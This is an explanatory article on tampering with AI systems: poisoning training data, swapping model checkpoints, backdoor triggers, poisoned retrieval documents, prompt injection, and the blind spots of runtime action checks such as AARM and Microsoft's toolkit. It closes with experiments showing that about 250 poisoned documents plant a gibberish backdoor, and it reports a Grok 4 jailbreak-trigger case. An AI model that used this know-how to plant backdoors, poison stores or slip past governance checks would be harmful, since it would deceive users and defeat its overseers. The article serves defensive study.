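# Security of AI training data, model pipelines, retrieval stores and system prompts

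## How an AI system is assembled and where it can be altered

The behaviour of an AI system built on a language model depends on the data its developers trained it on, the model file it runs, the documents it looks up and the instructions its operator gives it. Anyone who can alter one of these can change what the system tells its users without touching the program code around the model. Researchers study such tampering as part of adversarial machine learning, the field concerned with attacks that exploit how these systems learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the field a common taxonomy and glossary. It dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

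Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer staff questions about leave, expenses and parking. An outside developer collects data, trains a model and releases it. The company downloads this model instead of training one from scratch, connects it to its own documents and writes instructions for it. Different organisations often carry out these steps, as Vassilev and colleagues note, so the company relies on people it has never dealt with.

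### From web text to a checkpoint

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives the model most of its knowledge. The developer feeds in text and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights needs 11 trillion tokens of training text. Nobody can write or check that much by hand, so developers scrape it from the web.

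Data poisoning means placing or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Outsiders can attempt it at this stage, and may need only to publish a web page that the developer's crawler collects. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended influence. Banerjee adds in a separate post that poison entering this early also has to survive all the later training.

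Whatever survives lasts as long as the model, because deleting the web page afterwards doesn't change the weights. The damage can also spread to any model built on the first one, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their allies.

A pretrained model continues text, so it makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the example pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues describe, people first write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people then compare outputs, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly.

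Most of this data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne treat tampering with it as mainly an insider threat. They expect such attacks to succeed more often than attacks through the web, since an insider can study the filters, and they suspect that developers vet this data less strictly. Outsiders can sometimes influence it too. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately gather fine-tuning data from large numbers of people, and Banerjee and Aarne mention users who could press "thumbs up" on bad answers until the model shifts. Poison at this stage again reaches every user of the model. If the company does some fine-tuning itself, for instance on old helpdesk replies, its staff can write to that data, and the damage stays within the company.

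The developer then saves the weights as a checkpoint, a file that others can load, run or train further. An attacker who gains access to where the file is stored can replace it with a compromised version trained separately, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. This is one form of model poisoning, which means altering a model's weights or training process so that others receive a compromised model. Another is publishing a compromised checkpoint for people to download. Careful handling of the training data doesn't prevent a swap, because the substituted model wasn't trained on that data. The company can at least use a signature from the developer to check that it has the right file. A poisoned checkpoint affects everyone who loads it until they replace it.

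A buyer would most fear finding a backdoor in a checkpoint, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues call the trigger a "backdoor pattern" and use "trojan" for a hidden malicious modification that responds to such a signal. They note that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or people would stumble on it. Suppose an assistant answers every question correctly except those containing one odd phrase. If the company's tests don't include that phrase, they won't reveal the backdoor. Fine-tuning may not remove it either, since researchers have built backdoors that persist through fine-tuning. However, the attacker must influence the model twice, first to plant the behaviour and again to get the trigger in front of it.

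A backdoor can come from either kind of poisoning. The two terms differ in what the attacker controls, the data or the model itself.

Cruder damage to the weights is easier to spot. Weights set to zero are plainly visible. Random noise makes the model suddenly worse at prediction, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that drop to stand out against the developer's records from earlier in training. A company that downloads the file usually doesn't have those records.

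### Indexing the company's documents

The checkpoint contains no information about this company's leave policy. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval store, and gives the model what it finds along with the question. The company can update the assistant's information by changing a document, without retraining the model, but anyone else who can change a document can alter that information too.

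The search matches texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each document, or each passage of a long one, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together. A vector store holds the embeddings. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and looks for the stored embeddings closest to its own. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

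Say that an employee asks "How much holiday do I get?" and that the embedding of this question is (4, 3). The store holds three documents:

- A, "Staff receive 25 days of annual leave", at (12, 5)
- B, "Managers approve absences within a week", at (5, 12)
- C, "The car park closes at 8 pm", at (−3, 4)

Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, compares the directions of two embeddings if one draws them as arrows from the same point. The system multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of both arrows. For the question and document A:

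$$\frac{4 \times 12 + 3 \times 5}{\sqrt{4^2+3^2} \times \sqrt{12^2+5^2}} = \frac{63}{5 \times 13} \approx 0.97$$

A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means the opposite direction. B scores 0.86 and C scores 0. If the system keeps the two nearest documents, the model receives A and B, even though neither shares a word with the question.

Now a colleague with access to the shared folder adds document D, a false leave policy whose embedding is (8, 6). The table gives the scores for the holiday question and a second one, about parking.

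| Document | Embedding | "How much holiday do I get?" (4, 3) | "Where can I park?" (−4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: annual leave | (12, 5) | 0.97 | −0.51 |
| B: absences | (5, 12) | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| C: car park | (−3, 4) | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| D: false leave policy | (8, 6) | 1.00 | −0.28 |

The search ranks D first for the holiday question, which pushes B out of the results. For the parking question, it retrieves C and B, so D plays no part in that answer. A poisoned document can affect an answer only when the search retrieves it, whereas a poisoned checkpoint is used to generate every answer, even if its backdoor is not triggered in most of them.

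Anyone who can edit a file in an indexed folder can write to the store, as can whoever runs the indexing and, if the company rents its vector store, anyone who breaks into that service. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, groups the indexing pipeline for private documents with the model weights and the system prompt as components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. A change lasts as long as the entry stays in the index, so deleting the original file does not undo it until the company indexes the folder again.

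That delay makes tampering hard to trace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by how long after planting they do harm. A malicious prompt can take effect at once or persist for the rest of a session. A planted entry in an agent's long-term memory can cause harm in a later session, and a backdoor in the weights can stay dormant indefinitely. Chu observes that in a memory attack, the planting looks like an ordinary write and the harm looks like an ordinary read, and no single session contains evidence of both. A planted document in the company's store raises much the same difficulty.

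### The system prompt and a single answer

Last, the company writes a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The software places it before the user's messages. It might tell the assistant to be brief, stick to company policy and send legal questions to a human. Anyone who can edit the assistant's configuration can rewrite the prompt. An edit affects all staff from their next conversation and lasts until somebody reverses it. Staff are unlikely to notice the edit itself, because the system prompt is part of the hidden context, which is everything the model receives that the user does not see, including tool descriptions.

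When the holiday question comes in, the software joins the system prompt, documents D and A and the question into one text, and the model generates a continuation. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such applications to this step, because the model does not receive data and instructions through separate channels. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker enter database commands in a field meant for data.

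Prompt injection is text from a user or document that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text as a user, which normally affects only their own session. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in a document or web page, and the user is often the victim. The attack can then recur for everyone whose question retrieves that document.

Document D could contain an instruction to the model, or it could just give the wrong number of days. A filter that looks for stray instructions might catch an instruction but would not catch the wrong number. Action-level governance, which checks each action an AI agent attempts against a policy, would also miss the wrong number, since a wrong answer about leave need not involve any action.

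### How NIST classifies the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as the assistant. They classify attacks by stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, to black-box, where the attacker has little beyond the ability to send queries.

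One taxonomy lists four goals for attacks on generative systems: availability breakdown (stopping people from using the system), integrity violation (making it produce what the attacker wants), privacy compromise, and misuse enablement (getting around the owner's restrictions). One technique can serve several goals. For example, a backdoor might make one model give answers its owner has prohibited, and might corrupt ordinary answers in another.

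Poisoning attacks also differ in breadth. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so routine performance figures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it on any input that contains the trigger. Both can leave average performance almost unchanged.

The taxonomy lists four capabilities that an attacker on a generative system may have, and most of the people in the example have one of them. The web publisher has training data control, as does anyone who writes fine-tuning examples. Whoever swaps the checkpoint has model control, the colleague with the shared folder has resource control, and an employee at the keyboard has query access. The administrator who rewrites the system prompt doesn't fit any of the four, partly because the report leaves attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks to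 other taxonomies. An operator still has to plan for that person, and Dehghantanha does include an insider who could plant instructions in the system prompt.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity concerns whether someone has altered an asset. Confidentiality, which writers on adversarial machine learning often call "privacy", concerns whether someone has read it without permission. Either can fail without the other. A thief can copy the weights without changing them, and a stranger can poison a web page without seeing any of the developer's secrets. They also need different defences. Encrypting the fine-tuning data keeps thieves from reading it but doesn't stop an authorised worker from adding bad examples.

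| Asset | If someone alters it | If someone reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model may learn the wrong behaviour | Little harm for public pages, more for private or licensed text |
| Fine-tuning examples | As above, usually through an insider | Private or proprietary material leaks |
| Checkpoint | Everyone who loads it gets the altered model | Serious if the developer keeps the weights secret, irrelevant if it publishes them |
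| Documents and vector store | Answers that draw on the altered entries go wrong | Company records leak |
| System prompt | Every conversation changes | Depends on what the operator put in it |
| Question and answer | One person gets a wrong answer | Personal details may leak |

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received too little attention. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights against theft, but they know of no equivalent for tampering. The definition of integrity that NSA, CISA and FBI use covers both whether data has changed unexpectedly and how far people can trust it because of its origin and history. The first is easier to test. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can show whether a web page has changed since the developer collected it, but a page written as poison from the start will pass this check.

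### What each kind of evidence can establish

Claims about these attacks rest on experiments, incident records and arguments from a system's architecture. Researchers can establish cause by training the same model with and without the planted examples. If only the model trained with them misbehaves, the examples are the likely reason. Experiments cannot show how often attacks happen, because the researchers chose the model, the amount of planted data and the attacker's access, and Vassilev and colleagues note that this much control over training is difficult to get in the real world. Incident records show that something happened outside a laboratory, though often not why, and they are a poor basis for estimating how common attacks are. Banerjee describes how Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, trained on posts full of one researcher's jailbreak prompts and would then drop its safety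 restrictions in response to a short phrase. The researcher had apparently not set out to poison anything. Records also miss the attacks that worked best; Banerjee makes this point about sabotage between states, where victims prefer silence and attackers have no reason to publicize what they did.

An argument based on a system's architecture can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but only as far as its premises hold. Chu divides an agent into layers and argues that a defence reading only one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack whose payload enters only at another, because the defence receives the same input with or without the attack. This follows if the payload leaves no trace in the layer the defence reads, but a payload can enter at one layer and leave traces in another. Document D, for example, enters through the vector store and then changes the text of the answer,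 so someone comparing answers with the official leave policy could catch it.

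## What checks on an agent's actions can and cannot see

So far the company's assistant only answers questions. Suppose the company turns it into an agent by giving it tools, which are programs it can call to look up staff records, file leave requests, approve small expense claims and send email. A mistake could now lead the agent to file a wrong leave request, and an instruction hidden in a document could make it send an unwanted email. Action-level governance is meant to prevent such actions. Software outside the model intercepts each action the agent attempts and checks it against the operator's policy before letting it run.

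Simple versions of these checks are already common. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on deployed models, lists products from Amazon, OpenAI and Google in which developers declare which tools a model may call and what form the tools' inputs must take. In February 2026 the independent researcher Herman Errico published a specification for a fuller system, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*. Errico treats the model and the code that runs it as potentially compromised, because they process text from strangers and nobody can verify the model's reasoning. Errico therefore places the check at the point where a decision becomes an operation on another system.

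The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, took on the specification that April (*CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, 2026). Its later draft, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, uses AARM as the enforcement part of a ten-layer architecture for running agents.

### How AARM decides on an action

Errico defines an action as six pieces of information:

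$$a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)$$

Here *t* is the tool, *op* the operation, *p* the parameters, *id* the identity, *ctx* the context and *ts* the time. Identity covers the person the agent is working for, the account it uses, the session and the permissions attached to each. Context covers what has happened in the session so far, starting with the user's original request. After each action, the system adds the action, its output and derived signals, such as how sensitive the data was, to the context.

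A policy then maps the action and the accumulated context *C* to one of five decisions:

$$\pi : (a, C) \to \{\text{allow, deny, modify, step up, defer}\}$$

"Modify" lets the action run with changed parameters. "Step up" holds it until a person approves, and "defer" holds it until the system has enough information to decide. If that information doesn't arrive in time, the system denies the action by default.

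Each policy consists of a condition, a decision and a priority that settles conflicts with other policies. One of Errico's example policies denies any email to an outside address once the session has accessed personal data. Neither reading customer records nor sending email is suspicious by itself, so a check that looked at one action at a time would allow both.

For example, a manager asks the assistant to send the payroll office a list of who is on leave next week. The assistant queries the staff records, which the company has labelled as personal data, and the label goes into the session's context. The assistant then tries to send the list, and the table shows this attempt with two different recipients.

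| Part of the action | Email to payroll | Email to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Email | Email |
| Operation | Send | Send |
| Parameters | Payroll's address, the list | An address outside the company, the list |
| Identity | The manager, through the assistant's account | The manager, through the assistant's account |
| Context | Request for a leave list, staff records read, personal data | Request for a leave list, staff records read, personal data |
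| Time | Monday, 10:30 | Monday, 10:30 |
| Decision | **Allow** | **Deny** |

The condition has three parts, all of which must hold. Both emails use the email tool and follow access to personal data, but only the second has an outside recipient. The policy therefore denies the second email before it leaves the company, while the company's general permission to send email covers the first. In both cases the system signs a record, which Errico calls a receipt, of the action, the context and the decision.

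The context available to the policy depends on where the company puts the check. A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it handles low-level events such as a program opening a network connection. It can't tell that the program is sending an email, let alone what the manager asked for, so Errico doesn't accept such a monitor as a complete AARM system. Code inside the agent has access to the original request and the agent's memory, but other code can bypass it more easily. A gateway between the agent and its tools falls in between.

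Companies often use several of these checkpoints together. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) warns that this relies on an unstated assumption that the policy gives the same decision at every checkpoint. The code at one checkpoint may describe an action differently from the code at another, so the policy engine receives different inputs and may reach different decisions about the same action.

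### Same input, same verdict

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, require policies to be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Otherwise an auditor could not reproduce a decision later. This sensible requirement also limits what a policy can do about tampering. Suppose that *(a, C)* is the input to the policy in a run that somebody has tampered with, and *(a′, C′)* is the input in an honest run. Then:

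$$(a, C) = (a', C') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a, C) = \pi(a', C')$$

If the policy allows the action in the honest run, it also allows the action in the other one.

The inputs don't have to match completely, because a policy tests only the fields named in its condition, and differences elsewhere cannot change the result. The honest run can also involve a different request, as long as an honest agent could sometimes have good reason to take an action with the same values in those fields.

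This argument holds even if tampering leaves many traces in the context, as long as no policy tests for them. It therefore assumes less than Chu's, which holds only if the payload leaves no trace in the layer that a defence reads.

The company lets the assistant approve expense claims of up to €50. Suppose a backdoor makes the model approve a €40 claim that it should have refused. The policy checks the tool, the operation, the amount and the assistant's permissions, and all four are the same as for a valid €40 claim. The model's weights are not part of the policy's input, so it cannot detect the backdoor. Errico therefore puts training data poisoning and weight manipulation out of scope, and leaves them to controls over where models come from.

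*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a compromised agent stays within its permissions while pursuing someone else's goals. The paper calls monitoring the agent's behaviour "structurally ineffective" in this case because each action fits the expected pattern. That seems slightly too strong. A backdoor that approved hundreds of bad claims might show up in the totals, and Errico lists unusual volume among the signals that a policy can use. A single bad approval would not create unusual volume, so such a policy would miss it.

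Suppose document D, the false leave policy, promises 30 days instead of 25. An employee asks the assistant to book their full allowance, the search retrieves D, and the assistant files a request for 30 days. Company policy lets staff file their own leave requests, so the request goes through.

Here the context may well contain the evidence, since AARM records what tools return. The input would then differ from that of a run without D, but it would look just like the input of an honest run after the company had really raised the allowance to 30 days. To tell the two apart, the policy needs the correct number from somewhere other than the document. The company could cap that parameter at 25, and AARM requires support for such limits. Somebody would then have to update the limit whenever the leave policy changed, and do the same for every other fact the assistant might act on.

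Errico classifies altered files and database records as "environmental manipulation", a threat that AARM only partly addresses. The proposed remedies are tracking where inputs came from and looking for unexpected changes. Both could help with D, but they depend on information about the document rather than the leave request.

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to send legal questions to a human by emailing the legal department, and a check reviews each email before it goes out. If an administrator deletes that instruction, the assistant may start answering the questions itself. The check then has no attempted action to judge, because the assistant no longer tries to send the emails.

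*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy language that comes close to covering omissions, because permission for an action can carry a duty. For example, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of security, and the system raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. But the duty arises only after the system has permitted an action, so no duty arises when an assistant simply answers a legal question.

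Kaptein and colleagues have a more direct remedy. When the company registers an agent, their system computes a hash, a kind of checksum, from the agent's definition, including its prompts. It recomputes the hash at the start of each task and blocks the task if the two differ. This would catch the deleted line because the check covers the prompt. The check's value depends on who may register a new version. It wouldn't help with a checkpoint poisoned before registration, because the poisoned version would be the one on record.

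Suppose the employee only asks how much leave they get, and the assistant wrongly replies "30 days" without calling a tool. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), version 1.0 of the specification, excludes this case by definition because it distinguishes autonomous actions from "advisory or informational outputs". *The Two Boundaries* (2026) likewise separates governing effects, such as database writes and messages, from governing what a model says, which developers try to shape through training and content filters.

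The company could work around the definition by treating every reply as a message the agent attempts to send. The check could then examine the text of the answer, but it would still need an independent record of the right number. The employee may also book a month-long trip based on the reply, and no policy on the assistant's tools covers that booking.

### Forbidden actions stay forbidden

The argument fails when tampering changes something that a policy tests. Suppose a backdoor, a planted instruction or a rewritten prompt led the assistant to email the staff records to an outsider. The policy in the table would deny the email in all three cases, even though it has no information about what caused the attempt.

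Errico points out that a persuasive story about an urgent request from the chief executive might well sway a model but makes no difference to a flat prohibition. Joshi and colleagues compare these checks to access control in an operating system, which can't keep a user from being tricked into running a malicious program but limits what the program can do. An attacker who controlled the model completely could still take only the actions the policy allows, as long as the agent could act only through the check. Kaptein and colleagues call that condition an architectural assumption rather than a proven fact, particularly for agents that can run code.

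Errico also wants to catch permitted actions that don't fit the user's request. Systems at the higher of AARM's two conformance levels should use embeddings to measure the distance between the original request and a description of the current action, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity. In one of Errico's examples, a user asks for a summary of sales for the company's leadership, and the agent tries to email customer data to a partner. The example gives this a distance of 0.72. Errico offers no universal threshold for what is too far and recommends that operators calibrate their own on known good and bad sequences.

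A measure like this should work best when tampering changes what the agent's action is about. Booking 30 days of leave is about as close to "book my full allowance" as booking 25 days is, so the distance would probably not reveal document D.

Errico claims that AARM partly covers two threats. For prompt injection, the policy applies to an action's parameters regardless of who suggested them, and a mismatch with the user's request can lead to a denial. For memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent carries into later sessions, Errico says that AARM mitigates the threat but does not fully prevent it, because it works on sessions and not on the memory store itself.

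Version 1.0 goes further, requiring a conformant system to address eleven classes of threat. One is memory poisoning, which it defines broadly enough to cover contaminated retrieved documents. But none of its nine requirements has the system examine a document or memory entry before the agent reads it, so in practice the system addresses memory poisoning by catching the bad actions that result.

If the company later discovers document D, it can still use the receipts to find sessions whose recorded context includes the document and correct the leave requests that followed. This works only if the check could record what the assistant retrieved.

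### Microsoft's account of its own toolkit

Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April and advertised a component that gathers evidence on all ten AI agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software risks. But in *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, part of the toolkit's documentation, Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit governs what agents do, not what they "think or say".

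The toolkit doesn't govern the knowledge that agents consume either. It doesn't check where a retrieved document came from, whether the document is current or whether the agent should have it, and it doesn't track which sources influenced a decision. If an agent subscribes to a live data feed, the toolkit can approve the subscription but doesn't inspect what arrives afterwards, so it would miss poisoned or outdated data in the feed.

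Microsoft also warns that the toolkit allows every action if a developer forgets to load any policies, while its dashboard may still show the agent as governed. For production, the company recommends a strict mode that denies everything the operator hasn't explicitly allowed.

A second document, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Microsoft, 2026), assesses version 1.1.0 of the toolkit against OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models. It is an internal self-assessment from April 2026, not an audit. Microsoft found that the toolkit fully mitigated none of the ten risks, partly covered nine and left one out of scope. The ten categories come from OWASP's 2023 list, and the document adds preliminary notes on two categories new in 2025. The table shows the entries closest to the threats discussed here.

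| Risk | OWASP list | Rating | What the toolkit offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | 2023 | Partial | Checks on writes to agent memory | Any control over training |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | 2023 | Partial | Signing, software inventories, detection of changed tools | A supply-chain scanner that blocks as well as reports |
| Model theft | 2023 | Out of scope | Only indirect help, such as activity logs | Control over model hosting |
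| System prompt leakage | 2025 | Partial | Detection of planted marker text | A dedicated safeguard for the prompt |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 2025 | Partial | Checks on writes to retrieval stores | Checks when the system retrieves an entry |

The toolkit's "partial" rating for training data poisoning is generous. Microsoft says that training, fine-tuning and data selection are outside the toolkit's scope. The rating is based on MemoryGuard, a component that protects an agent's memory and retrieval stores while the agent is in use. This is useful, but it doesn't protect the training data.

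MemoryGuard does more than check actions in the usual sense. Before the agent saves an entry, it scans the entry for embedded instructions, code and suspicious characters. It logs the attempted write and blocks it if the check itself malfunctions. It can also use hashes to detect later changes to an entry. A control at this point could stop a planted instruction before any agent reads it, but it could not stop the plain wrong number in document D.

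In the version Microsoft assessed, the adapters that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks did not call MemoryGuard, so operators had to connect it themselves. Microsoft found the same pattern across six of the ten risks, where the toolkit had detection modules but its standard integration didn't use them to block anything. Enforcement was strongest in tool security and privilege control, as one would expect of a product that checks actions.

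The launch announcement and the self-assessment give very different impressions, partly because they refer to different OWASP lists and use different standards of evidence. Microsoft says its mapping for AI agents is based on whether a capability is present, while the stricter assessment is based on whether the code enforces it and how it holds up in adversarial tests. It expects the stricter method would expose similar gaps in the mapping for agents.

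Some details may have changed since April. The consultancy Rubinlake, in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes the packages as preview releases that may change in incompatible ways, and Microsoft's limitations page mentions plans for version 4.0. Microsoft does not appear to have published a newer version of the assessment. Better integration could close many of the gaps the assessment lists, but the exclusion of training has more to do with the toolkit's design, because the toolkit connects to models and doesn't train or host them.

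### Judging sequences of actions

Microsoft also acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't detect when individually permitted actions are suspicious in combination. In the company's example, an agent finds a confidential personnel document through a permitted search, then summarises it in a permitted chat message. Microsoft says it is building policies for whole workflows.

Kaptein and colleagues start from sequences. They call the steps that an agent has taken its path, and each of their policies has the form

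$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0, 1]$$

where *A* is the agent, $P_i$ its path so far, $s^*$ the step it proposes and Σ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate policy *j*. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path. A system prompt telling the agent to behave isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes bad paths less likely without preventing any of them.

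The shared record matters when no single agent breaks a rule. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a system that tracks both can detect the violation.

Their policy against leaking data shows how a graded score works. If the proposed step sends data outside, the policy divides the highest sensitivity level that the agent has touched by the maximum level. An assistant that had read level-3 data on a scale up to 5 would score 3/5 = 0.6. The system then combines the scores of all policies:

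$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If a second policy gave the same email a score of 0.5, the combined score would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The system lets the step pass, pauses it for guidance or approval, or blocks it and ends the task, depending on thresholds the organisation chooses.

The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and two policies about outside email are obviously related. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores together could block an action that no single policy would.

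Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company all three authors are affiliated with. The implementation currently treats the scores as severity ratings because nobody has enough data to calibrate them as probabilities.

Whether checking an agent's path helps against tampering depends on whether the tampering makes the path look unusual. In one of their scenarios, a customer service agent retrieves a support ticket with planted instructions and then discloses account data. They would require a classification step before any action on personal data, which gives the system a chance to intervene. Document D doesn't produce an unusual path, because the company wants the assistant to look up the leave policy and then file a leave request.

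Joshi and colleagues prefer to judge each action separately, whereas other systems verify an agent's whole trajectory, in some cases by probabilistic inference. Judging actions separately allows a fixed rule and a quick answer, in under 10 milliseconds in their preliminary measurements, but loses some ability to recognise a harmful combination of permitted steps. AARM is designed to catch such combinations with fixed rules that can refer to accumulated context, but Errico leaves open how to follow data once a model has summarised or paraphrased it.

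### Checks that complement one another

Giving a check more of an agent's history does not help if the history lacks the fact the check needs. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* therefore proposes attestation, in which a suitable institution confirms in advance that a condition holds, such as that a licence is valid or that software passed its tests. In the leave example, the personnel department's system would have to confirm the employee's entitlement before the assistant could file the request. It would not confirm the extra five days, so the assistant could not file it. Attestation covers only conditions that somebody thought to require, and it is no more reliable than the institution that provides it. The paper suggests it for high-stakes actions, alongside ordinary checks on everything else.

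Joshi and colleagues similarly say that their system does not defend an agent's reasoning from manipulation, and that benchmarks of resistance to prompt injection measure a different property. A more robust model attempts fewer bad actions, and a good policy stops some of those it still attempts. They think neither can replace the other, and the cases above don't contradict this.

Microsoft recommends four layers: filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the toolkit, validation in the application itself, and isolation of the infrastructure. For the 30-day leave request, validation in the application is the most promising, because a leave system that holds each employee's entitlement can reject the request. The employee who only asked a question gets less protection. An output filter might catch an invented answer, but "30 days" accurately reports what document D says, so comparing the answer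 with the retrieved text would confirm it. The company therefore has to keep D out of the store or find it there.

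## Experiments on poisoned pretraining data

A company can read a suspicious document, but it can't inspect the text its model learned from, because the model's developer collected that text and may never have published it. The company's safety therefore depends partly on how much text an attacker must plant to change the model.

Until 2025, researchers mostly expressed the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer than small ones, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more text to reach 0.1% of it. Later experiments suggest that some attacks need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the training data contains.

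### How a model learns a rare association

A model in pretraining learns to predict the next token. Suppose 250 documents contain a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data, and nonsense follows it every time. Adding a billion documents without the trigger doesn't change that 100% rate, because those documents contain no evidence about what comes after the trigger.

A common word would make a poor trigger. If a word planted in 250 documents also appeared in a million ordinary ones, nonsense would follow it in only about 0.025% of cases, and the model would predict best by mostly ignoring the planted text.

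The model still behaves normally on prompts without the trigger for a similar reason. Such prompts resemble the clean documents, and training on those still makes sensible text more likely.

This arithmetic applies to a model that fits its training data perfectly. It can't be used to predict how many examples a real model needs to learn the association, or whether later training gradually removes it.

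Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small poisoned sets that sometimes failed to produce a backdoor. When they mixed the same poisoned examples with clean ones of the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable. Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned examples could link the bad behaviour to either the trigger or the task as a whole. The clean examples show the same task without the bad behaviour, so the model learns to link that behaviour to the trigger.

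### The percentage assumption

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how much of a real dataset an outsider could change. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content later, so whoever owns an address by then controls what the developer receives. The researchers estimated that someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

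Carlini and colleagues also considered Wikipedia, which releases periodic snapshots that developers use for training. A malicious edit that gets into a snapshot stays there even if editors soon reverse it on the site. They estimated conservatively that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied how such text would affect a language model. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their dataset, so they estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone. They poisoned 0.1% of the data and trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Then they fine-tuned each model into an assistant on clean data.

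| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after the clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, with gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Favouring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Persisted |

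The harmful-request backdoor probably fared worst because safety training teaches a model to refuse such requests. The clean training did not address a model producing gibberish after a strange string.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the share of poisoned data in the gibberish attack. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001% of the data, but not at 0.0001%. Because all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.001% always meant 1 million tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of tokens.

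### Two hundred and fifty documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

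This made eight combinations of model and data. Souly and colleagues poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was again to output gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens.

To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

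$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that a language model assigns to token *i*. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes, and the match was closest with 500 documents.

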